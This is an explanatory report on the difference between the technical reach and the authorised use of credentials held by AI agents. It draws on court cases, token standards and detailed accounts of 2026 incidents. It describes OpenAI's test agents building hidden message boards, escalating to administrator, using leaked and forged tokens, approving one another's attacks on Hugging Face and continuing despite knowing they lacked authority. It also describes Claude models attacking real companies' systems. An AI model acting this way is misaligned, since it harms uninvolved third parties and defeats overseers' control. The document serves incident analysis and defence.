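# Technical reach and authorised use of credentials held by AI agents during evaluations

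## What a valid credential proves and what it leaves open

A credential is anything that a person or program presents to a server to gain access, such as a password, a cryptographic key, a certificate or a token. The server checks the credential to determine whether to carry out the request. AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by operating software) often hold credentials while evaluators test them, and sometimes they find more during the test. An agent's technical reach is everything it can get servers to do by using the credentials and connections available to it. Its authorised use is the part of that reach that someone with the authority to do so has permitted for the current task.

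A credential usually makes more possible than its holder is authorised to do, and the receiver's checks do not show how much more. This difference mattered in practice in 2026, when OpenAI's agents used credentials in an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and when Anthropic's Claude models mistook systems they could reach for systems they had permission to use. Courts had dealt with the same difference much earlier, in cases about employees.

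### Two employees with working logins

*RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999), a law report carried by the Society for Computers and Law, describes a credit analyst at an American Express office in Florida. She was authorised to open the records of customers who owed the company money, but she was also able to open accounts she had not been assigned. She did so and passed the details to accomplices, who forged credit cards and obtained large sums. The United States sought to extradite one alleged accomplice, Allison, from Britain. The central question was whether the analyst's access was "unauthorised" under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*.

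A magistrate and then the Divisional Court thought it was not. They followed *DPP v Bignell*, an earlier case about two police officers that treated "control" of access as authority to make the computer function. In August 1999 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, reversed them. It held that the analyst needed authority to access the actual data she opened, and that authority over similar data was not enough. In the leading speech, Lord Hobhouse read "control" as the power to "authorise and forbid", not the physical ability to operate the machine. The High Court judge Heather Williams (2023) later relied on his speech in *Szilard Bellencs v Hungary*. Lord Hobhouse also required permission for the kind of access, which suggests that permission to read a record does not extend to changing it.

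The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), under a different statute and on somewhat different facts. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his patrol-car computer and his own valid credentials to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. An acquaintance was paying him around $5,000 for the search, as part of an FBI sting. Van Buren knew that department policy allowed searches only for law-enforcement purposes. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

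The justices reversed by six votes to three. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, read the phrase as covering people who enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not people who have an improper reason for taking information from places open to them. She called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a user either can or cannot enter a system or an area within it. The majority warned that the government's reading would make it a federal crime for an employee to read the news on a work computer against company rules.

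The two rulings are closer than their outcomes suggest. The majority agreed that Van Buren had broken his department's policy, but it had to decide which breaches of permission the statute punishes. A footnote left open whether only a technical barrier counts as a gate or whether a limit in a contract or policy does too. The American Express analyst's case would depend on that question, because the software let her into accounts that her employer's instructions put off limits. She opened the wrong records, while Van Buren opened a record he was entitled to see but did so for the wrong reason, and an agent with a working token can do either.

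### What a token carries

Authentication establishes who or what is sending a request, while authorisation determines whether policy, delegation or consent allows the action. People often confuse the two. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes them because each can fail without the other. For example, an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes the same distinction for tools, since the tools available to an agent show what it can invoke but not what it is allowed to invoke.

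Many of the tokens that agents hold are bearer tokens. Under the standard definition, in the Internet Engineering Task Force's RFC 6750 (2012), anyone who has a bearer token can use it in the same ways as any other holder, without proving control of a cryptographic key. To reduce the risk of misuse, the standard requires encrypted connections for sending these tokens and recommends that issuers restrict each token to its intended receivers and keep lifetimes to an hour or less.

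Some tokens are random strings that the receiver looks up in a database. Others carry information themselves, most often as a JSON Web Token, the format the IETF defined in RFC 7519 (2015). A JSON Web Token is a short block of text fields with the issuer's digital signature. Each field is called a claim and contains a statement about the token, such as who issued it, which server it is for or when it expires.

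Suppose an evaluator wants an agent to download version 2.1 of a software package called libfoo from a repository, and gives the agent a token to do so. The token might carry the following claims.

| Claim | Field name | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | iss | The evaluator's login service |
| Subject | sub | Agent run 17 |
| Audience | aud | The package repository |
| Expiry | exp | 18:00 today |
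| Token scope | scope | Read and write packages |

The subject is the person or program that the token is about. An issuer could enter the evaluator's name there instead of the agent's, and the repository would then have no sign that an agent was involved. The audience is the receiver or receivers the issuer made the token for. The scope is the kinds of operation the token allows, which in this example include writing because the repository offers no narrower scope.

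RFC 7519 defines the issuer, subject, audience and expiry claims and makes them all optional, so a token with no expiry can still conform to the standard. The IETF registered the scope field later, in RFC 8693 (2020). The example token does not mention libfoo or give the reason for the download.

### What the receiver's checks establish

When the agent's request arrives with the token attached, a careful repository would take roughly the following steps. RFC 7519 allows steps that do not depend on one another to be done in any order.

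1. The repository reads the issuer claim and looks for that name among the login services it trusts. A match shows that the repository's owner has agreed to honour tokens from the evaluator's service.
2. It verifies the signature with that issuer's key. Success shows that someone who held the issuer's signing key made the token, and that nobody has altered it since. It shows nothing about how the token got to the sender.
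3. It compares the expiry claim with its clock, usually with a few minutes' allowance for clocks that disagree. If the agent finishes its task at noon, the example token still works for six more hours. A signed token also goes on passing this check after the issuer has withdrawn it, unless the repository separately asks the issuer about withdrawals.
4. It looks for its own name in the audience claim. RFC 7519 obliges a receiver to reject a token whose audience claim leaves it out. This is what keeps a token for the package repository from working at, say, the payroll server.
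5. It reads the subject and finds the matching account. With a bearer token, this tells the repository which account the issuer had in mind. The sender could be anyone who has got hold of a copy.
6. It compares the operation in the request with the token scope. RFC 6750 gives failure at this step its own error code, "insufficient_scope", separate from the code for an expired or otherwise invalid token.
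7. It applies any local rules of its own, for example that this account may not touch packages belonging to another team.

A request that passes all seven checks carries a genuine, unexpired token from a trusted issuer, is made to the right server, and is for a kind of operation that the token's scope includes. These checks are valuable, and most of computer security rests on checks like them. But only the comparison with the token scope and the local rules depend on the request. The other steps examine only the token, so they would give the same result whatever the agent asked for.

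The sequence does not include the task limits, meaning the targets and actions that the evaluator permits for the exercise. These limits may be in the agent's instructions, in a contract between the evaluator and the repository's owner, or known only to the evaluator. Similarly, the American Express analyst's computer evidently did not check her instructions about which accounts to work on.

### Acceptance, delegation and match

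A receiver can accept a credential even if nobody entitled to delegate authority for the action has validly delegated it to the agent. Even when someone has, the request may not be the one they permitted.

The question of acceptance is the easy one, because the receiver's log usually settles it.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. Delegation occurs when a principal passes some of its authority to an agent, or when one agent passes some to another. Answering the delegation question requires tracing authority back to its source. Surapani and colleagues describe five layers through which it may pass, namely a human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, a main agent that plans the work, sub-agents that it starts, and the tools or servers at the end. Delegation can fail at any layer. A user may ask for something that the deploying organisation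 prohibits, and an organisation may install a tool that a particular user has no right to use. A principal also cannot pass on more authority than it has. For example, an evaluator who only has download rights cannot give an agent the right to publish packages, even if the token's scope field lists that permission.

Even when an agent's authority has been validly delegated, the details of its request may not match what was approved. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has it reviewed and sends it to a named recipient. Suppose the assistant has valid authority to send the reviewed report but sends an earlier draft instead. Nobody had approved sending that draft. A request can also stop matching over time. If the user withdraws approval while a message waits in a queue, the assistant may send it when it is no longer permitted.

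Zhou and Zhang also point out that each boundary in such a workflow needs its own authorisation decision. Permission to read a record does not include permission to send its contents to an outside processing service, and permission to use that service does not cover release to the final recipient.

A receiver's answer and the true state of permission can therefore combine in four ways.

| | Someone entitled has permitted the action | Nobody entitled has permitted the action |
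|---|---|---|
| Receiver accepts | The agent downloads libfoo 2.1 with the evaluator's token | The analyst opens a customer account outside her instructions |
| Receiver refuses | The agent tries the same download at 18:10, after the token has expired | The agent presents the repository token at the payroll server |

When a repository refuses a download because the agent's token has expired, the evaluator still wants the package, but the refusal does not permit the agent to look for another credential that might work. The agent stays within authorised use if it repeats the request with a fresh token from the evaluator, but not if it uses a colleague's token from a shared folder, even though the package is the same and the repository would accept either token.

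There is a respectable argument for treating a system's acceptance of a credential as permission to use it. In a brief in Van Buren's case, the legal scholar Orin Kerr urged the US Supreme Court to count only "code-based" limits, the ones that software enforces. One attraction of this view is that users can tell whether a server has let them in, while rules in contracts and handbooks may be long, vague or forgotten. The Court's majority had a related worry that, under the government's reading, guilt could depend on whether an employer had worded a rule as a limit on use or on access.

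According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, an employee commits the offence of unauthorised access only if her employer had clearly defined the limits of her authority. Prosecutors look for those limits in the employment contract, oral advice and office practice. They must also prove that she knew her access was unauthorised, since recklessness is not enough.

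There are good reasons to use the code-based view to decide criminal liability, but it seems much weaker as a guide to what an evaluator has permitted. Token scopes are coarse, administrators make mistakes, and the evaluator can state the task limits in the same message as the token. The English condition applies fairly well to evaluations. If the evaluator never said which repository operations were out of bounds, it is harder to say that the agent disregarded a limit, even if nobody had permitted what it did.

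### The confused deputy

Authority can also be misused when the program that holds it is not malicious. Norm Hardy described the standard example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company that sold computer time kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write to any file in that directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

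The user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf with no way to determine whose authority it was exercising. Hardy concluded that a program should receive a file's name and the permission to use it together, in a single object called a capability. The compiler would then have written the debugging output with the user's permission and the statistics with its own, so the attempt to write to the billing file would have failed.

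*DPP v Bignell*, the case that misled the lower courts about the American Express analyst, is close to a human version of this situation. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, two police officers were allowed to request information from the police national computer only for policing purposes. They asked an operator to look something up for private reasons, which the operator didn't know about. The House of Lords thought it possible to take the view that the operator had acted within his authority, because his job was to answer requests that officers made in proper form. On that view, there was no offence of unauthorised access.

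An AI agent can easily be put in the compiler's position, because text in the web pages, documents and program output it reads can influence what it does next. Security researchers call it prompt injection when somebody plants such text on purpose. Surapani and colleagues class this as a variant of the confused deputy, since the agent uses its user's authority to act on the planted text. Such an agent breaks a principle stated by Zhou and Zhang, that information may inform a decision without granting any authority. For instance, a trusted directory can supply the address of an approved recipient, but this does not authorise the agent to send that recipient anything more.

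The receiver cannot distinguish a deputy acting on planted text from one acting on its principal's wishes, because the token and all seven checks are the same in both cases.

### Five requests to compare

The libfoo download and four variations on it can distinguish most of the failures that matter. Request 1 is the original download. In Request 2, the agent uses the same token to write a file to the repository. In Request 3, it reads another company's private data with a token it found online. Request 4 repeats the download from a different agent run that has copied the token. Request 5 is identical to Request 1, except that the agent plans to extract an answer from the package, which the task rules forbid.

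With ordinary bearer tokens, and with the broad token scope in the example, the results are as follows.

| Request | Does the receiver accept? | Did valid authority reach this agent? | Is it what the evaluator permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Download libfoo 2.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Write a file to the repository | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Read another company's data with a found token | Yes, if the token still works | No | No |
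| 4. Repeat the download from another run | Yes | No | Same download, wrong run |
| 5. Download libfoo 2.1 to extract a forbidden answer | Yes | Yes, for the download | The visible details match, the purpose does not |

Receivers may well accept all five requests, but only Request 1 is authorised use. Engineers have tried to bring what receivers accept closer to what is permitted by issuing a token for one task, checking the chain of delegation behind it, making it usable only by its intended holder, binding it to a single request, and having a broker keep it outside the agent.

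Request 2 resembles what the analyst did. In both cases the credential works, but the action goes beyond what its holder was supposed to do with it. The agent might have a sensible motive, such as saving a log where the evaluator will find it, but that would not give it permission. Zhou and Zhang observe that different paths to the same goal can need different permissions, and that finishing the task does not show that the agent stayed within its permissions.

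Request 3 is the clearest violation, and the evaluator's consent could not authorise it. The data belong to another company, which has given the evaluator no authority to pass on to the agent. Someone was careless to leave the token where an agent could find it, but that does not show that the company meant to give the public access.

Request 4 is harder to condemn for its effects, since the repository loses nothing by serving the same package twice, but it does damage the evaluation. The token's subject claim still names run 17, so the repository's log attributes both downloads to that run. The evaluator may also have meant the other run to work without the package, in which case that run's results would be worthless as a comparison.

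The repository cannot detect the misuse in Request 5, because the token, sender, operation and package are all exactly as the evaluator intended. The forbidden step comes afterwards, when the agent opens the package in its own environment and looks for the answer. Van Buren likewise had valid access to the database but searched it for a purpose that the rules excluded. His department could at least ask him later why he had run the plate, whereas an evaluator who suspects Request 5 has to look at what the agent did with the package, because the repository's records for Requests 1 and 5 will be the same apart from the time.

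## The credentials OpenAI's agents used in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Their assignment was ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw in software that the evaluator supplies. When they got stuck, many of them looked for help on the internet.

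The agents used many credentials. OpenAI had issued one, strangers had left others in public places, and the agents stole or forged the rest. The receiving systems accepted credentials from all these sources, so whether an agent was authorised to use one has to be judged by where it came from and who was entitled to lend it, not by whether it worked.

### The test environment and the two investigations

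According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI intended to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Because agents often need to install software packages, the sandboxes could reach OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a package repository made by the company JFrog. Artifactory had internet access, which made it an intermediary between the agents and the outside world.

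Two models took part. One was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. OpenAI ran both without its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure their full ability.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not tell which model was behind it. Three days later, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity on its own network, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion (Willison, 2026, *Now we have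 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI is the only source for the events of May and for most of its own response in July. It brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier episode in which its agents took over a wiki, and that it confirmed the episode only after Reuters had written about it. An event's absence from OpenAI's account is therefore weak evidence that it did not happen. OpenAI's page of updates, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, still ranks the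 Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified.

The other main source is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the events in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the adequacy of OpenAI's remedies. The researchers could not query the internal model or inspect OpenAI's infrastructure directly, and they had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI could also redact non-public information.

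They also had far more material than three people could read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators caught several of the model's mistakes and expect that others remain, so METR's counts are best treated as good estimates.

### A shared credential for fetching packages

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared an Artifactory credential by design. It was meant to let agents install packages, but it also let them write files.

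The agents seem to have discovered by accident that they could write files to Artifactory. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that referred to documents on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but wrote a file there in the process. OpenAI's table of events lists an earlier file, from 20 April. On 12 May a different agent needed a protein database that its task had left out, and it saved a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day more agents found such notes and added their own. Over the following weeks agents came to use the repository as a message board.

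OpenAI says explicitly that the agents built this first board with the credentials it had given them and without exploiting any vulnerability. Artifactory accepted the writes because the credential allowed them. OpenAI ran the repository and had issued the credential, so it was entitled to decide what the agents were authorised to do with both, and it had authorised them to fetch packages. This corresponds to Request 2 in the libfoo example, where the agent uses a download token to write a file.

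The argument that OpenAI permitted writing by issuing a credential with write access is somewhat persuasive for the first note, which did no harm and whose author may not have known of any limit. It is less persuasive for what agents did later. METR paraphrases an agent that reasoned in July that the board was risky because its task did not tell agents to help each other. That agent was able to post to the board, but it evidently did not conclude from this alone that it should.

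Because many workloads legitimately held the same credential, Artifactory also could not use it to tell them apart. With the credential, Artifactory could establish that a note came from some OpenAI workload with package access, but not which one.

On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator's credential. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the repository as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on until the volume of their activity made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July. Responders discovered only then that someone had administrator-level control of it.

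### A second board that needed no credential

OpenAI took the repository offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt copy running early the next morning. It stopped giving the shared credential to new research workloads, blocked the parts of Artifactory that the agents had exploited, and restricted the kinds of request they could make. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

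They built it by creating directories in Artifactory's cache and using the directory names as messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent responsible used "unauthenticated WebDAV requests". WebDAV extends the web's standard protocol with commands for managing files and directories, and an unauthenticated request carries no credential. In METR's slightly different account, agents could create the directories with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The agent that founded the main board had noted that it could browse Artifactory's interface without logging in.

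The two descriptions are compatible. The rebuilt repository apparently let anonymous callers do whatever installing a package requires, including creating directories in the cache. An agent needed only a network connection to the server, which OpenAI had to leave in place for agents to install anything. Removing the shared credential was a sensible response to the June break-in, which had depended on it, but it didn't change what Artifactory allowed callers to do without a credential.

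Removing the ability to create directories might not have been enough either. METR found another board that had started about five hours before the main one. There, agents requested pages with invented names, and the cache recorded those names where other agents could read them. A fetch request can therefore carry a message if other users can see that it was made. As METR understands it, Artifactory was not designed to keep users' activity separate.

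By 20 July, the part of the cache that held the main board contained about 20 million entries. Roughly 1.2 million were messages or fragments of files that agents had sent each other. After a first look at the rest, METR had the impression that less than 5% of them came from ordinary use of the repository. This rough figure suggests that only a small share of what this part of the server accepted was authorised use.

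The agents had no credentials at first. Soon afterwards, on 9 July, Artifactory issued them access tokens valid for a year in response to anonymous requests. Their later attempts to gain administrator privileges failed. A receiver that checked one of the tokens would have found it genuine, but nobody at OpenAI had decided that the agents should have it.

### Tokens that other people had left in public

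Software developers sometimes publish their credentials by mistake, for example by leaving a token in a file they upload. The agents searched for such mistakes and found many. On 13 May, one agent used an exposed Hugging Face token, one of the smaller finds, to look for a missing file.

| Date | What agents found | Where it was | What the receiver then accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Six Hugging Face user tokens | Public internet | A new repository, and a small web application that relayed the agents' requests to other sites |
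| 9 July | A login for a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | An archive of a public text-sharing site | Uploads of software images, stolen credentials and other files |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face user tokens with write access | A public dataset on Hugging Face | Uploads of datasets, including some that agents used in the break-in |

OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July intrusion. But in both cases, each token belonged to a user who could have delegated its use to an agent but had not. As in Request 3, the evaluator's consent could not have replaced the user's.

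OpenAI had given agents in one of the May training runs internet access through a controlled service, so they were authorised to read public pages. This did not authorise them to use a token that appeared on one of those pages, because a token lets its holder act in somebody else's name. Hugging Face would have attributed the new repository to a user who knew nothing about it.

From 9 to 13 July, the agents used the account at Organization 1 to store credentials and attack files from an intrusion into another company. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first uploaded files 45 minutes after they found the login. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the service beyond the use of that one account, whose owner has the most cause to complain.

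The agent that found the 14 tokens checked that the accounts had write access and then posted the tokens to the message board. (OpenAI gives the figure of 14, while METR's narrative mentions two working credentials at this point.) From then on, any agent that read the board could write to Hugging Face through a stranger's account. This might not have been possible if each token had worked only for the holder of a particular key.

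METR reports that Hugging Face rejected some agents' requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server, not because of the tokens the agents presented. To try to get around this, the agents sent requests to Hugging Face from a program they had already broken into, which a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company.

Agents also applied for access to several gated datasets, which people can download only with the owner's approval. METR found that some of the applications succeeded. One agent chose a stolen token from an account that looked well established, because it expected that to improve its chances of approval. The datasets' owners were entitled to grant access, but OpenAI has seen no sign that agents managed to open accounts of their own, so the owners presumably thought they were approving the people whose accounts the agents were using. If so, they authorised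 those people and not the agents.

### What a signature proves after a key is stolen

Between 11 and 19 July, agents also broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI and took production credentials and signing keys. Receiving systems accepted tokens that the agents made with those keys.

The signature check explains why the receivers accepted the tokens. The issuer keeps a private key k and gives receivers the matching public key K. To sign a token with the text m, the issuer computes s = Sign(k, m). The receiver then runs Verify(K, m, s), which succeeds only if somebody who could use k produced s from exactly that text.

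A receiver normally also concludes that the issuer decided to grant what the token describes. That conclusion further assumes that only the issuer can use k and that the issuer signs only what it has decided to grant. The receiver cannot confirm either assumption by examining the token.

Someone who steals the private signing key can write a token's claims as well as sign them. They can name any account as the subject, choose the right audience, set the expiry far in the future and give the token the widest scope available. The token will then pass the receiver's checks on those claims as well as the signature check. On 12 July an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The token's signature was valid, but neither the user nor Hugging Face had permitted the download.

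The administrator token of 26 June broke the second assumption. No agent had stolen Artifactory's key at that point. Because of the flaw, Artifactory signed the token itself, so the signature was genuine even though nobody had decided to make the agent an administrator.

On 13 July, agents took the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material and code for forging tokens in a part of the cache that anyone could read, where earlier agents had left them. They made a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to replace the key, but it did not yet know that anyone had taken it. Deleting the administrator accounts that agents had created would not have worked, because anyone with the key could still make new tokens.

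Hugging Face was quicker to revoke and replace the credentials the agents had stolen. METR reports that agents discovered on 13 July that theirs no longer worked. One agent reported to the board that a Hugging Face token was now conclusively invalid.

### Credentials that worked for one machine

One set of credentials stolen by an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol gave it only limited access. Hugging Face runs many of its services on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs over a group of machines. The group is called a cluster, each machine is a node, and the programs run in units called pods. The agent's stolen credentials were temporary and belonged to one node. The cluster accepted them and let the agent read information about that node and its pod, but refused its requests for wider listings of the cluster and for the cluster's stored secrets.

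This is an example of attenuation. Whoever set up the cluster had given the node less authority than the cluster as a whole, so anyone who stole the node's credentials got only that lesser authority. The refusals limited what a theft could achieve, but they did not separate authorised requests from unauthorised ones, because the agent had no more right to read about that node than about the others.

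This may not have helped Hugging Face much overall, because a narrow credential protects the rest of a system only if the same intruder can't reach a broad one. Around midnight on 11 July, a different agent used a stolen credential for the company's access-management tool to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. It then obtained read-only access to a cluster's inventory with rights equivalent to an administrator's. Agents ended up with administrator-level or host-level access in several clusters.

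### How many agents took part and what they understood

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in its log of the intruders' actions. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production workers.

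Many of the agents understood that they were exceeding their task limits. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol examine samples of 10 to 30 runs. In these samples, agents often remarked that they were exceeding their limits, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI quotes another agent that noted the group was using a leaked token, called this "arguably unauthorized", and added that it still had a goal to reach. The samples are small and a model sorted them, but the quotations are hard to interpret differently.

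Knowing the limits of their authorisation seldom changed what the agents did. METR found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do either, but it kept using other stolen credentials.

The agents asked each other for permission. They announced plans on the board and waited for objections, and they developed conventions for telling the others to hold, go ahead or stop. One agent that had gained access to some cloud credentials noted that nobody on the board had prohibited using them outside Hugging Face, and inferred that it was free to see what they gave access to. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

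No agent on the board had received authority over Hugging Face from a principal, so the agents could not authorise one another to act there, however many of them agreed. Their approvals resembled delegation, and some agents may well have taken them for it, since OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate and hand work to one another in other settings. The practice did restrain an agent on one occasion, when it asked whether it should email a dataset's owner from an account it had reached through the break-in at Modal. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first appears to have dropped it.

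### Unsolved tasks and the effect of a production prompt

OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any of its models. These tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The episodes in May began similarly, with agents that lacked a file they needed.

Being stuck probably drove the agents to search more widely, and OpenAI regards it as a significant factor. But stuck agents also tended to work longest, and OpenAI found that participation in the board rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed, so it is difficult to say how much being stuck and working longer each contributed. An impossible task does not give anyone more permission. An agent with no authorised way to finish can still report that it has failed, though OpenAI notes that its models rarely gave up.

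After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic system prompts it uses for research models with the system prompt and harness from one of its products. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before its task, and a harness is the software that connects the model to tools. The product's prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such compromises could fall to less than 1% of the baseline.

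This suggests that agents became far less likely to misuse their technical reach without anyone having to reduce it. But the figure is a proportion of the earlier rate, which OpenAI does not give. The prompt and the harness also changed together, so the test does not show which of them mattered. OpenAI describes the harness as that of Codex, its coding tool, in one passage and as that of ChatGPT in another.

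Even a hundredfold reduction may be too little when agents can share what they find. If it applied evenly to the roughly 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and on 10 July a single agent shared 14 working tokens with the whole board.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI's first measures, on 20 July, were to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disable 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. Responders also blocked ExploitGym from running. They cut off the sandboxes' access to Artifactory and later removed it from that environment, so the agents could no longer use it to get packages or exchange messages. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal model.

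The longer-term plan relies mostly on isolation. OpenAI is restricting outbound connections to a short list of approved destinations and requiring high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. The plan also requires OpenAI to isolate, restrict or replace any supporting service that remains reachable, so that agents cannot use it to get around the controls as they did with Artifactory. OpenAI is also adding training data about unauthorised access and building tools to find weaknesses and shut down evaluations quickly.

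The plan also includes software that monitors the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI believes its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI is judging the system on an incident it has already studied closely. The response to alerts was also a problem. In June, an alert reached the staff on call, who recognised the improvised message board but let the evaluation continue. Under the new procedure, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

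OpenAI writes that least privilege, giving each program only the access it needs, remains as vital as ever. But its plan of action does not include separate credentials for each agent or narrower credentials for each task. If agents in the rebuilt environment again share one credential for a service, that service will have the same difficulty telling them apart.

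## Claude models that took reachable systems for permitted ones

In a second group of incidents, Claude models mostly wrote that they were within their task limits, unlike OpenAI's agents, which often wrote that they were exceeding theirs and then carried on. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. When the models came across strangers' systems, they treated those systems as part of the exercise. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a company it knew was real.

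### Seven runs with unintended internet access

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered 141,006 evaluation runs. In August the company realised it had missed some runs with internet access, and among them found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated 9 September, gives the fullest account.

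All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the machines had live internet access, although Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that there was none. Anthropic also did not specify in the prompts which systems the models were allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products.

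| Model | Whose system it entered | Why it treated the system as part of the exercise | Credentials involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | It could reach the company from the exercise network, and the names matched | Credentials that it took from the company's systems |
| Mythos 5 | A security vendor | It described the internet as simulated | Credentials that the vendor's scanner leaked |
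| An internal research model | A company near its assigned target on the network | It took the machine for another competitor's target | Access tokens and passwords |
| An early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 (a version saved during training) | A third party | It took the machine for part of the exercise | A password listed in a file |

### Opus 4.7 and the company with a matching name

The flag in Opus 4.7's exercise was the name of a user of the fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with an almost identical name, whose web application was on the public internet.

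Opus 4.7 wrote that this was a real website and that it could reach the site from its workstation. It downloaded all the users' email addresses, counted 433 users, described them as real, and tried to work out which of them was the flag. It then read their data, deleted an account and copied chat histories. The attack ended when the application stopped responding.

The model relied on being able to reach the company from the exercise network and on the company having the right name. Neither fact is evidence that the company had agreed to take part. The American Express analyst's authority over similar accounts was not enough, and a similar name is a weaker connection.

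Anthropic's false statement about internet access makes the mistake easier to understand. If the exercise network had been sealed, the model could have reached only what the people running the exercise had put there. But once Opus 4.7 had recognised a real website with real users, it had good reason to doubt that the network was sealed. It dropped that assumption and still treated what it could reach as part of the exercise.

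Traces of one agent's unauthorised access could easily look to the next agent like signs that the system belongs to the exercise, and this may have contributed to the model's mistake. The model found accounts on the company's system with addresses such as ctf@example.com ("CTF" is short for "capture the flag"). Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had created these accounts. Late in the run, the model reasoned that the exercise's designer had added a user to the database specifically to be the flag.

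### How Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission

To find out what would have stopped the model, Anthropic reran parts of the transcript using a method it calls resampling. Researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, edit what comes before the cut and let the model continue from there. Another language model then judges whether the continuation still includes the action being studied. When the researchers want to see several further steps, a Claude model simulates the tools' output.

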